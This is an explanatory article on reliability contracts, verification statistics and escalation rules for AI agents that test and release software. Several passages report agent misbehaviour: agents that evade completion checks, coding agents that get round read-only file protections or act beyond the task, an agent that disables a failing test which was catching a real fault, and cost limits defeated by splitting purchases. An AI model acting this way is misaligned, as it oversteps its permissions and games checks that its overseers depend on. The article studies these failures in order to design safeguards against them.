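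Orzechowski and colleagues compared this method with four common ways of judging completion, including the agent's own report and a language model that reads the transcript. Between them, the four passed some tasks that had missed the deadline and failed to pass some that had met it. When the researchers used the independent verdict to decide which completions to accept, every accepted completion agreed with later observations. Tasks still unresolved after a deliberately added delay were marked as unverified, not reported as successful.

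In a delivery pipeline, the condition might be that 5% of live requests reach the new version within ten minutes. An independent check can verify this without asking the agent, but it won't detect wrong shipping costs unless the condition covers them. The researchers also exclude agents that try to evade the check.

### The AgentSLA language

To agree on such measures, a customer and a provider need a common way to write them down. Jouneaux and Cabot (2025) propose one in *AgentSLA*. They start from ISO/IEC 25010, the current standard for software quality, and add sustainability, autonomy (defined by how much interaction with the user the agent needs) and properties of the output, such as conciseness and consistency. They also extend existing entries to cover fairness and accountability.

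An AgentSLA document is a machine-readable JSON file. Each of its guarantee terms names an agent, any preconditions, and one or more objectives. The published example requires the average time to the first token to stay below one second over the last ten messages. A metric can include an uncertainty value, which ordinary SLA languages lack, and the metric's provider has a confidence score.

The language also has a drift metric, which subtracts the average over one window from the average over the next. This detects sudden changes better than slow ones. If accuracy falls by one percentage point per window, an objective that permits a two-point fall will never trigger, even after accuracy drops from 95% to 75%. To catch slow declines, a team would need to add a fixed minimum for accuracy.

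Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that they have only partly validated the quality model in real systems, though they have discussed it with industrial partners. Some characteristics, including creativity, have no precise metric yet. Users cannot define their own metrics, so a team that wants to promise a rate of forbidden deployments has to find a suitable metric on the existing list. Their software checks that a document has the right structure, but generating monitors from the document is future work.

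The AgentSLA paper also acknowledges that an agent receiving an AgentSLA document will ignore it, because SLAs are not part of Agent2Agent, the protocol intended for exchanging it. An SLA can still work if the agent ignores it, just as a web server's uptime promise works because someone measures the server and pays if it fails. However, AgentSLA has no running monitor yet, and its published structure has no place for a penalty. Google distinguishes agreements from objectives by what happens when a target is missed, and by that test an AgentSLA document is a set of objectives.

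Jouneaux and Cabot review quality models and specification languages, not vendors' terms, so this research does not establish whether any commercial vendor promises good behavior in its published SLA. A buyer therefore has to check which events trigger compensation. If only downtime and slow responses do, the vendor has not breached the agreement when its agent promptly restarts the wrong database.

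### How many runs a promise needs

Once a team has chosen a measure, it needs enough runs to support the number it promises. Averages are a poor guide for an agent that works unattended, because people rely on it to succeed again and again. The agent benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k for this purpose, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same scenario. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

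pass^k = p^k.

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, so an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k trials succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, so it is worth checking which metric a vendor quotes.

The figure of 0.66 assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. If the agent instead always succeeds on 95 scenarios out of 100 and always fails on the other five, the average is still 95%, but pass^8 is 0.95. Most agents probably fall between these extremes, and p^k is the lowest pass^k consistent with the average. A team can find the five bad scenarios and send them to a person, but it can't do this if the agent fails at random, because any scenario could fail.

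For prohibited actions the target is usually zero, and the question is what a clean record proves. If the true violation rate is q, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a ceiling of 1%, a team therefore needs about 300 clean runs. A single violation raises the requirement considerably:

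| Ceiling on the violation rate | Runs needed with no violations | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Song's release rule requires a perfect score on safety scenarios, each run three to five times. With 20 scenarios and five trials each, a perfect score means 100 clean runs, which supports a ceiling of about 3% on the violation rate. An agent that commits a safety violation in 1% of runs would pass 37% of the time. The rule is useful for catching frequent violations, but a perfect score is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

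The runs must also give the agent an opportunity to break the rule. If only one in ten does, 300 clean runs contain 30 relevant ones, and the ceiling on the violation rate in those situations is nearly 10%. Repeating one scenario 300 times is weak evidence about how the agent handles others. The count should start again when the provider changes the model. A team that makes 50 deployments a day can collect 300 runs in six days, but a team that makes five a week would need more than a year, and the provider would probably change the model before then.

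Even a well-supported ceiling of 1% allows ten violations in 1,000 runs. That may be acceptable for badly formatted comments but not for deleting customer data, where no realistic amount of testing will bring the ceiling close enough to zero. A team should instead remove the agent's permission to delete that data and use testing for behavior that permissions cannot control.

This arithmetic assumes that the team chose the number of runs in advance. In practice, people watch a dashboard and release when the figure looks good, which gives them many chances to stop on a lucky streak. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a test that remains valid however often someone looks. It works like a bet against the claim that the agent succeeds at most 80% of the time. The stake starts at 1. With one of their settings, each success multiplies it by 1.125 and each failure halves it. If the true rate is exactly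 80%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,

so the bet gains nothing on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the team may reject the claim. This takes 26 successes in a row, and each failure adds about six more. In 8,000 simulated series at exactly 80%, the worst of six settings produced a false certificate 4.7% of the time.

Once the test has issued a certificate, later failures do not withdraw it. In one check, the certificate remained in place through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically sound, because the earlier runs had already provided the evidence, but it means a team needs a separate alarm to detect when its agent has stopped working.

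### A gate with three outcomes

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail, for cases where there is too little evidence to decide. The program runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

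Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

The deployment gate uses the same three verdicts to compare a new version of an agent with the old one over a suite of scenarios:

- It deploys the new version if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's tools, paths and other features.
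- It blocks the new version if any scenario fails.
- It sends the decision to a person if no scenario fails but at least one is inconclusive, or if coverage is too low.

The program reports these decisions to the pipeline as exit codes 0, 1 and 2. Pipelines normally treat any code other than 0 as a failure, but a team can configure code 2 as a warning. If the pipeline continues after warnings, the new version goes live without the manual review that code 2 is meant to trigger, so the review is enforced only if code 2 stops the pipeline.

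Cost is the main obstacle. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. For ordinary pipelines, he recommends a cap of 30 runs per scenario and a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. He considers this adequate for detecting drops of 15 points or more, but his own formula for a fixed-size test requires 106 runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75%. Sequential testing reduces the average number of runs, but a cap of 30 would still leave many comparisons inconclusive, and people would have to decide them.

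In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs from 100 to 22, but the agents passed every run, which is an easy case. His calculated example gives a more typical saving, from 109 runs to an average of 52 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. No success rate fell during the experiments, so they don't show whether the gate would catch a real decline. The reported 86% detection rate is for changes in behavior, such as different token counts or numbers of steps, which might be harmless.

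The paper also reports a saving of 100% from analyzing recorded runs instead of new ones. This can show whether past runs broke a contract, but it cannot work for a new version, which has no recorded runs, as Bhardwaj says in the theoretical part of the paper. A deployment gate usually has to check whether a new version is worse than the old one.

### When one agent checks another

Many teams would rather add a reviewer than run hundreds of tests. If a coding agent makes a serious mistake in one change out of ten and a reviewing agent misses one in ten of those mistakes, one change in a hundred should get through with a serious mistake. This assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to fail on the changes where the coding agent failed.

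In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on 18,000 missions in which one agent did part of a task and handed it to a second. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from another vendor (Google's Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand and scored the results with ordinary code rather than a model.

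When both agents used the same model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second 37.2%. Both failed in 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Both failed in 2,177 of the 2,418 missions where at least one did, which is the 90% overlap already mentioned.

The handoff explains some of the overlap in the agents' failures, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. But failures also overlapped heavily in two smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's output, so the handoff can't explain all of it.

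To see what this means for more capable agents, suppose that each fails one run in ten and that the 90% overlap still holds. Let x be the share of runs in which both fail. At least one fails in 0.1 + 0.1 − x of the runs, so

x = 0.9 × (0.2 − x)

1.9x = 0.18

x ≈ 0.095.

Both agents fail in about 9.5% of runs, not 1%, and the second agent adds very little protection. Carrying the overlap over to agents that fail less often is an assumption, however. An alternative is to carry over the odds ratio, which compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded. The two methods give similar results for agents that each fail 10% of the time:

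| Second agent | Measured overlap | Both fail, same overlap | Both fail, same odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 73.6% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Different model, different vendor | 79.5% | 8.9% | 7.5% |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 5.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Using a different model reduced the association between failures in all three experimental set-ups. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference, though the researchers had predicted one. They draw no general conclusion about vendors because they tried only one model of each kind. Ministral 8B was also weaker than the others and failed about half its missions, which lowers the overlap between failures for reasons unrelated to shared weaknesses.

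For a team choosing a reviewer, the size of the improvement matters more than its statistical significance. Even with a different model, both agents would fail in 7.5% to 9% of runs, far above 1%. One likely reason is that some missions are hard for every model. If a third of the missions were impossible and the rest trivial, any two agents would fail on the same ones. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from weaknesses that copies of one model share, but the high overlap between different models' failures suggests that difficulty explains much of the pattern.

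In a follow-up with a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, the second agent failed all 33 missions that the first agent failed. The first agent's errors may have carried over in the handoff, but the second agent did not correct them in any of those missions. Overall, the first agent failed 1.7% of missions and the second failed 5.9%. The overlap between their failures was 29%, and it was that low only because the second agent also failed 80 missions that the first did not.

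These missions only partly resemble pipeline work. They were retail and finance tasks, such as calculating orders, applying refund policies and checking transactions against limits. Checking whether a release meets a written policy is similar, but looking for a subtle bug in 2,000 changed lines is not. Responses in the experiment were also limited to 160 tokens. The scoring measured whether the second agent met its own contract, not how many of the first agent's mistakes it found, and an agent explicitly told to look for faults might do better. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect the effect to have the same direction for code but make no claim about its size.

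A team can measure how often its coding agent and reviewer fail on the same tasks by giving both agents old tasks with known answers. It will need many tasks, because if the coding agent fails 10% of the time, 500 tasks provide only about 50 failures on which to judge the reviewer. Compilers, tests and independent observations of the running service can also fail on the same change as the agent, but they don't share a model's weaknesses.

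### When every stage must succeed

Overlapping failures help when a pipeline needs every agent to succeed. If one agent repairs the build, a second writes the tests and a third deploys the result, more changes get through when all three fail on the same change than when they fail on three different ones. In the same-model condition, both agents succeeded in 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their separate success rates gives only 38.1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities, but their own proof shows that the product underestimates the reliability of a chain like this when failures tend to coincide. Multiplying failure rates is dangerous when estimating how often a worker and its backup will both fail, because the estimate is then too low.

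If nobody knows how the failures overlap, a worst-case floor is still available. With m agents that each succeed with probability p, the chain is least reliable when no two agents ever fail on the same run. The failure rates then add up to m(1 − p), and the chain succeeds with probability at least

max(0, 1 − m(1 − p)).

It is most reliable when all the failures coincide, and then it succeeds as often as a single agent. The gap between these extremes widens quickly:

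| Agents | Success rate of each | Worst-case floor | Independent failures | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 96.1% | 99% |
| 4 | 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% | 31.6% | 75% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

A team with a short chain of reliable agents might as well promise the floor, because it is almost as high as the independent estimate and requires no assumption about overlap. For long chains or unreliable agents, the floor is useless because it falls to zero.

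Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the floor by recording how often agents succeed together. Suppose each of three agents succeeds in 60% of runs and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. The simple floor, which uses only the individual rates, is max(0, 1 − 3 × 0.4) = 0. But the 60% of runs in which the first agent succeeds include the 46.5% in which the second also succeeds and the 46.5% in which the third also succeeds. These two groups must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 percentage points, so all three agents succeed in at least 33% of runs.

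The certificate applies the same reasoning to larger groups. A linear program finds the least favorable combination of all possible success and failure patterns that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error. In 717 missions with four agents, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. The certified floor for that rate was 24.6% using measurements of single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding groups of three.

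The calculation doubles in size with each additional agent, and the researchers used it on no more than four agents. A team that can run the whole chain often enough doesn't need this calculation, because the team can count complete successes and calculate an ordinary confidence interval. Either result applies only to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that the team measured, so replacing one model means measuring the chain again.

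## Escalation rules and a worked contract for a deployment agent

Even when a team knows its agent is right 95% of the time, it has to decide what the agent should do in the other cases. Song distinguishes three responses. An agent abstains when the evidence it needs is missing, stale or contradictory, and it names what is missing. It escalates when an accountable person should make the decision, even if the evidence is complete, as with a release that changes how an online shop pays refunds. It clarifies with the requester when a request has more than one reading, such as "release the payment fix" when two fixes are waiting.

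A log that records all three as "agent stopped" is of little use, because readers can't tell whether to repair a data source, find an approver or write clearer requests. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), the agent gives each abstention a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. The coordinating software then opens an escalation to the right person. CHAP also lets an agent attach a default answer to a clarifying question, in case nobody replies in time. This is convenient for small choices, but when the agent asks which of two fixes to release, the only sensible default is to release neither.

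Agents can also ask too many questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores an agent's questions by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that address a real obstacle) and recall (the share of obstacles that the questions resolve). If a task has five obstacles and an agent asks 50 questions, five of which are relevant and resolve all the obstacles, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 10%, so it scores 18%.

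### A failed lookup is not a clean result

Suppose a canary of the payment service has been running for 15 minutes when the agent's query to the monitoring system for failed payments times out. If the tool turns the missing result into a zero, the agent sees no failures and widens the release. Song's rule that a failed lookup is not a verified negative applies here, as it did to the security scan that timed out, so the agent must abstain or escalate.

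Song demonstrates the problem with a few lines of ordinary code and no language model. A function has to allocate 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centers. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the other's record is missing. A common programming shortcut replaces the missing value with zero, so the function reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts, just as it would if the second center really had no capacity. No model, however capable, can tell from this output which case it is, so the tool has to preserve the difference.

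An empty result is harder to interpret than a timeout. The monitoring system may find no failed payments because none failed, or because the canary never started sending data. Song leaves each contract to define when an empty result counts as a negative, depending on how completely the source covers the question. For a canary, a simple check is to request the total number of payments as well. Zero failures is evidence that the release works if the total is 900, but not if the total is also zero.

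### Low confidence

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) includes a common rule that an agent should escalate if confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. These conditions are reasonable, but the rule is weak if the agent itself reports its confidence, the cost and whether the action is reversible.

The right confidence threshold depends on two costs, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?*. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of the labor that an escalation takes. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average and escalating costs c_l. The agent should therefore escalate when

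(1 − p)c_w > c_l, or p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. If it costs 100 times as much, as it easily could for payments, the threshold is 99%.

The formula depends on an accurate p, which agents estimate poorly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct.

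| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the probability that a random correct patch received a higher estimate than a random faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A team can correct the averages using past results, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends doing so before treating such estimates as probabilities. But the correction does not improve the ranking. With a ranking score of 0.58, nearly every corrected estimate would be close to 35%, so a 75% threshold would escalate almost everything.

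A drop in confidence during a task was no better as a signal. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by similar amounts whether the patch was right or wrong. Prompting the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of faulty patches that received an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%.

These models are about a year old, and a higher success rate alone would narrow the gap. Better reasoning may not be enough, since the reasoning models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) predicted their own success no better than other models. Training looks more promising. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model to predict the outcome of text games and simulated shopping tasks, and its ranking score on recorded runs rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live text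 games, most of the gain came from recognizing difficult tasks. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained hard, and a deployment agent that releases the same service every night needs to do this.

Models also differ in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, in tasks such as forecasting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. A team that changes models may therefore change its escalation threshold even if the prompt stays the same. After fine-tuning, another model applied the cost formula almost perfectly when given the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time without it. Software can do that arithmetic, so the hard part is getting a trustworthy accuracy figure.

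### Irreversible actions

Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a complete record of the previous state exists, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Unknown tools count as irreversible until someone classifies them.

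Their draft registry covers 536 tools. When Sufi rated 148 of them, with suggestions from an AI, he agreed with the draft on 75 and chose a stricter class for 67. Many tools also carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The hints implied a different class from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools where the two could be compared. Neither comparison shows which label is right, but a contract that says only "escalate irreversible actions" leaves many of these classifications undecided.

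An action's class can also depend on what happens after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit in all eight cases where there was one. Payments are harder to undo, because the money has already moved. Kagai (2026), in *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery*, points out that a team cannot roll back a payment processor just by restoring the old program, because the new one has been committing live transactions.

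Even a trivial edit can have consequences that nobody can undo. *The CI Agent With Merge Rights at 3 AM* (tianpan.co) describes a scenario in which an agent decides at night that a failing test is flaky, meaning that it fails at random, and disables it. An engineer could reverse the edit in seconds, but the test had caught a real fault, and six days later a customer reports that a feature has been broken since Tuesday. The article therefore puts every action that reaches the main branch or changes the pipeline's configuration in the tier that needs human approval. New kinds of action also start in that tier.

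### Costs above a limit

An agent can get around a cost limit by splitting an action into parts, even if it doesn't intend to. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each passes the single-purchase check, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

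The remedy is to check the running total. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a cap on each transfer with a rule that adds each new amount to the team's spending over the past 24 hours. When several agents share a total, the system must also reserve the money before each one acts, or two agents could both spend the same remainder. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that reacted to the same price alert. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's risk limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared balance that reserved each purchase's estimated loss in advance, they never exceeded the limit. This method depends on realistic loss estimates, which are much easier to make for purchases than for deployments.

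Canary releases have the same problem. If three agents are each allowed to expose 5% of customers to a new version, up to 15% of customers could be using untested software at once.

The number of problems can also shrink before it is checked. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance pipeline that must escalate any case with three or more exceptions. One case starts with four, but successive steps resolve one, merge another as a duplicate and dismiss a third as immaterial, so only one remains at the check. A build agent could do the same with four failing tests by labeling one a duplicate, one flaky and one an infrastructure problem, and each label might be defensible. The escalation rule should therefore use the number of raw failures, before the agent has interpreted them.

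### Triggers outside the agent's judgment

Other triggers need no estimate from the agent at all. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the person responsible should set escalation conditions before the agent starts and refine them after inspecting what it did. For a pipeline, these conditions might include:

- The service has used half its error budget. Kagai calls this an autonomy budget, the amount of risk an agent may consume before a person must step in.
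- The agent has already rerun a failed test twice.
- The change touches a protected path, such as a workflow file or the list of disabled tests.
- The agent is disabling tests more often than it used to. tianpan.co gives the example of 30 in one quarter and 90 in the next.

Repeated requests can also use up a limited budget faster. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), temporary permissions draw on a budget that refills over time. Each request increases the amount deducted for later ones, even if the system refused it, and this effect halves after a set period. With a half-life of ten minutes and the strength parameter set to 1, an agent that made requests 10 and 20 minutes ago uses 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 times the normal amount for its next request. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, so delegating a request does not reduce the amount deducted. If the budget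 cannot cover an otherwise permissible request, the owner decides.

Escalation rules should also check hard limits before the agent's confidence. The sample code for managing a canary in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) does the reverse. It first checks whether the agent's confidence is at least 0.8, the minimum for acting without approval, and then checks the hard limits. If a canary breaches a hard limit while the agent's confidence is below 0.8, the code waits for a person when it should roll back.

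### When nobody answers

A person may not reply to an escalation sent at 3 a.m. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs a model's tools, compares three designs: denying the request after a timeout, waiting indefinitely, and waiting with one reminder. It concludes that the software should never answer for the person while it is running. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) instead gives the approver a deadline, after which a safe default takes effect.

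The second approach suits a pipeline better, because a canary may keep failing payments while the request waits. The system should never treat a missing reply as approval. At the deadline, it can return the service to a safe state and record for the agent that the request expired without a decision.

The safe choice depends on the action. For a canary, it is usually running the old version, and for a disputed test, it is leaving the test on and the merge blocked. Reversing a half-finished database change could lose data, so the safest choice there may be to stop and keep paging people.

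Escalation rules should also cover late answers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes giving each request its own identifier and rejecting answers to requests that are no longer open. Without this check, an engineer who taps "Allow" in the morning might release a version based on the previous night's test results. Song recommends testing that the agent halts before it acts and behaves correctly after both approval and rejection. Teams should also test what happens when nobody replies.

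### A contract for a payment service

The contract below is an illustration built from these sources, and no team has tested it. It covers an agent that tests a payment service and releases it to a canary. Most of the release thresholds come from Kagai's concept paper, which reports no measurements. The limit on reruns and the 15-minute response time come from Baqar and colleagues, and the 10 a.m. deadline comes from tianpan.co. The other numbers are examples, and a team would have to set its own.

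| Part | Clause | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | R01. The payments engineering lead owns this contract. The deployment system starts the agent only when a named payments engineer is on call. | Enforced limit |
| Scope | R02. The agent may test the payment service and release it to a canary in one zone. The deployment system rejects requests for any other service or zone. | Enforced limit |
| | R03. The agent chooses the smallest release that will show whether a change works. | Stated rule |
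| Prohibitions | R04. The deployment system blocks releases that have a known critical vulnerability, fall within a settlement window or overlap with a release of the settlement service. | Enforced limit |
| | R05. The agent may add tests. The file's owner must approve any change to an existing test, the list of disabled tests, a workflow file, an alert threshold or this contract. | Approval gate |
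| | R06. The agent never reports missing data as zero errors. | Stated rule |
| Credentials | R07. The agent has its own identity. Its credentials last one hour and cannot read payment records or grant access. | Enforced limit |
| Budgets | R08. Each release has $20 for model calls and two reruns per failed test, including use by sub-agents. | Enforced limit |
| | R09. The canary starts at 2% of traffic and may rise to 5% after two 15-minute windows without a breach. | Enforced limit |
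| | R10. An engineer must approve any share above 5%, any new attempt after a rollback, and every release once the service has used half its monthly error budget. | Approval gate |
| Metrics | R11. The deployment system rolls back the canary if at least five of its payments have failed in the last 15 minutes and its failure rate is above 0.1%. | Enforced limit |
| | R12. If the whole service's success rate falls below 99.5% over 15 minutes, the deployment system rolls back the canary and blocks new releases. | Enforced limit |
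| | R13. The canary's share cannot rise while its monitoring data is missing or stale. After five minutes without fresh data, the deployment system rolls it back. | Enforced limit |
| Escalation | R14. If payment confirmations take longer than three seconds, the canary's share freezes and the on-call engineer has 15 minutes to choose between continuing and rolling back. | Approval gate |
| | R15. Less urgent requests go into a queue, and the relevant owner decides by 10 a.m. | Approval gate |
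| | R16. The agent escalates any payment error it cannot match to a known fault. If a release request is ambiguous, it asks the requester. | Stated rule |
| Safe default | R17. When a deadline passes, the request expires, the old version receives all traffic, existing tests stay on and blocked merges stay blocked. The deployment system does this without the agent. | Enforced limit |
| | R18. The on-call engineer can revoke the agent's credentials with one command, which also withdraws its open requests. | Enforced limit |
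| Versioning | R19. The deployment system logs the contract version, the model version and the relevant clause for every action. | Enforced limit |
| | R20. After a change of model or contract, an engineer must approve every release until the agent has passed its tests again. | Approval gate |
| Expiry | R21. After 90 days, the access system stops issuing credentials until the owner renews the contract. | Enforced limit |

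Three clauses are only stated rules. If the agent breaks R06 by reporting missing data as zero errors, R13 still rolls the canary back. But if the agent breaks R16 by ignoring the unusual code that comes with a duplicate payment, nothing else in this contract will catch the fault, because the duplicate may look like two successful payments.

### The first night: errors in a canary

Suppose the service handles 3,000 payments a minute during a sale. At 1:00 a.m. the agent starts a canary with 2% of the traffic, or 60 payments a minute. In the first 15 minutes, one of the canary's 900 payments fails. That is a failure rate of 0.11%, which exceeds the 0.1% limit, so R11 also requires five failures. Without that condition, a healthy version that fails one payment in 2,000 would trigger a rollback in about 36% of 15-minute windows.

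The next window is clean, and at 1:30 the share rises to 5%, or 150 payments a minute. The new version runs short of database connections under the extra load, and 2% of its payments fail. The agent attributes the failures to the payment provider and recommends continuing, with 90% confidence. The deployment system does not use that estimate. The fifth failure comes about 100 seconds after the increase, when the canary has handled about 1,050 payments in the last 15 minutes. The failure rate is 0.48%, so all traffic returns to the old version. The on-call engineer gets a notification but has nothing to decide, and the agent's request to try again waits until morning.

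The success rate of the whole service would not have revealed this fault. A 5% canary that fails 2% of its payments lowers the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If the old version never failed, the canary would have to fail 10% of its payments to bring the service down to the 99.5% limit in R12.

The canary handled about 2,050 payments in all, and the rollback does not refund any customers it may have overcharged. Someone has to check those payments against the provider's records. The contract should probably name someone to do this, but as written it does not.

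If the monitoring system had stopped responding just before 1:30, the share would have stayed at 2% and the canary would have ended about five minutes later. This might delay a good release, but that does much less harm than widening a bad one without any data.

### The second night: a flaky test

At 3:10 a.m. a test fails. It checks that the service pays a refund only once, even if the request arrives twice. The agent uses its two reruns, and the test passes once and fails once. The agent concludes with 85% confidence that the test is flaky and proposes to disable it so the release can continue.

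The test's history suggests otherwise, since it has failed in only 2 of its last 400 runs, or 0.5%. If failures were random at that rate, the chance of another in two reruns would be 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. The test might have become less stable for some harmless reason, but the new code may well be the cause. Even if the agent's 85% confidence were perfectly calibrated, it would be too low to skip review. If wrongly disabling the test costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold is 99%.

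Under R05 the agent can propose the edit but cannot merge it. Nobody gets a page, because the old version is still running and the release can wait. At 9:30 an engineer reads the agent's request, looks at the new code and finds that two refund requests a few milliseconds apart both go through. By then the release has been delayed about six hours. If nobody had looked by 10 a.m., the agent's request would have expired with the test still enabled. The agent could then have submitted a new request, but it could not have treated the lack of a reply as permission.

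### Widening the agent's authority

A new agent should not start with all the authority in this contract. Baqar and colleagues propose four stages, each with a record that the agent must earn before moving on:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Record needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Recommend actions | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations |
| Approval | Act after a person approves | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions |
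| Narrow autonomy | Act alone within set limits | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |
| Conditional full autonomy | Act alone, subject to continuous audit and a kill switch | None |

The payment contract puts small canaries in the narrow autonomy stage and anything larger in the approval stage. Kagai also separates authority by task, so an agent might handle routine releases alone but need approval to change the structure of a database. The agent's record should be separated by task too, because 100 routine releases are poor evidence about database changes.

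These thresholds are a reasonable starting point, but meeting them is weak evidence of safety. An agent that gets 26 of 30 recommendations right could have a true accuracy of around 70%, and after 100 deployments without a violation, the true violation rate could still be nearly 3%. Agreement with approvers, like the override rate, also looks better when reviewers approve without reading. In Baqar and colleagues' own case study, the agent moved through the first three stages over eight weeks, but the results are partly simulated and the table and text give different figures, so the study does not establish that the thresholds are adequate.

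Attempts that a gate blocks should count against the agent. Disabling the refund test would have been a serious mistake, and only R05 prevented it. If the record includes only completed actions, an agent that relies on gates to catch its bad decisions will look ready to work without them.

Authority should also be easier to lose than to gain. A team could require the owner's signature for each promotion but let the deployment system return the agent to the approval stage automatically after one prohibited action. The agent should also return to that stage when its model is replaced, since its record is based on the old model's behavior.

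## Experiments with rules the agent is only told

Three clauses of the payment contract, including the rule never to report missing data as zero errors, work only if the agent follows them. Researchers can measure the effect of such a rule by running the same task with and without it.

Lim and Neo (2026) made this comparison in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, using three models and 100 real coding sessions, each extended so that the agent needed to change a read-only file. Without a written rule about such files, the models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, while Kimi K3 still did in 13% of sessions. A team can't use these percentages to estimate how often its own agent will override file permissions, because every test session involved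 a read-only file and a live pipeline may rarely contain one.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect in about 7,500 runs of 500 harmless tasks. In one task, the user asks an agent to tidy a directory that happens to contain the only copy of some production passwords. Software logged the agents' commands and file edits and checked them for actions outside the task. In matched scenarios, Claude Code took such actions in none of the runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the prompt left this out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took them in 1.1% of runs in one agent product and 27.7% in another, so a result for a model may not carry over to a different product.

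A short, explicit rule that the agent sees while it works can therefore be very effective, but most rules in a software project are longer and harder to see.

### Rules the agent has to find

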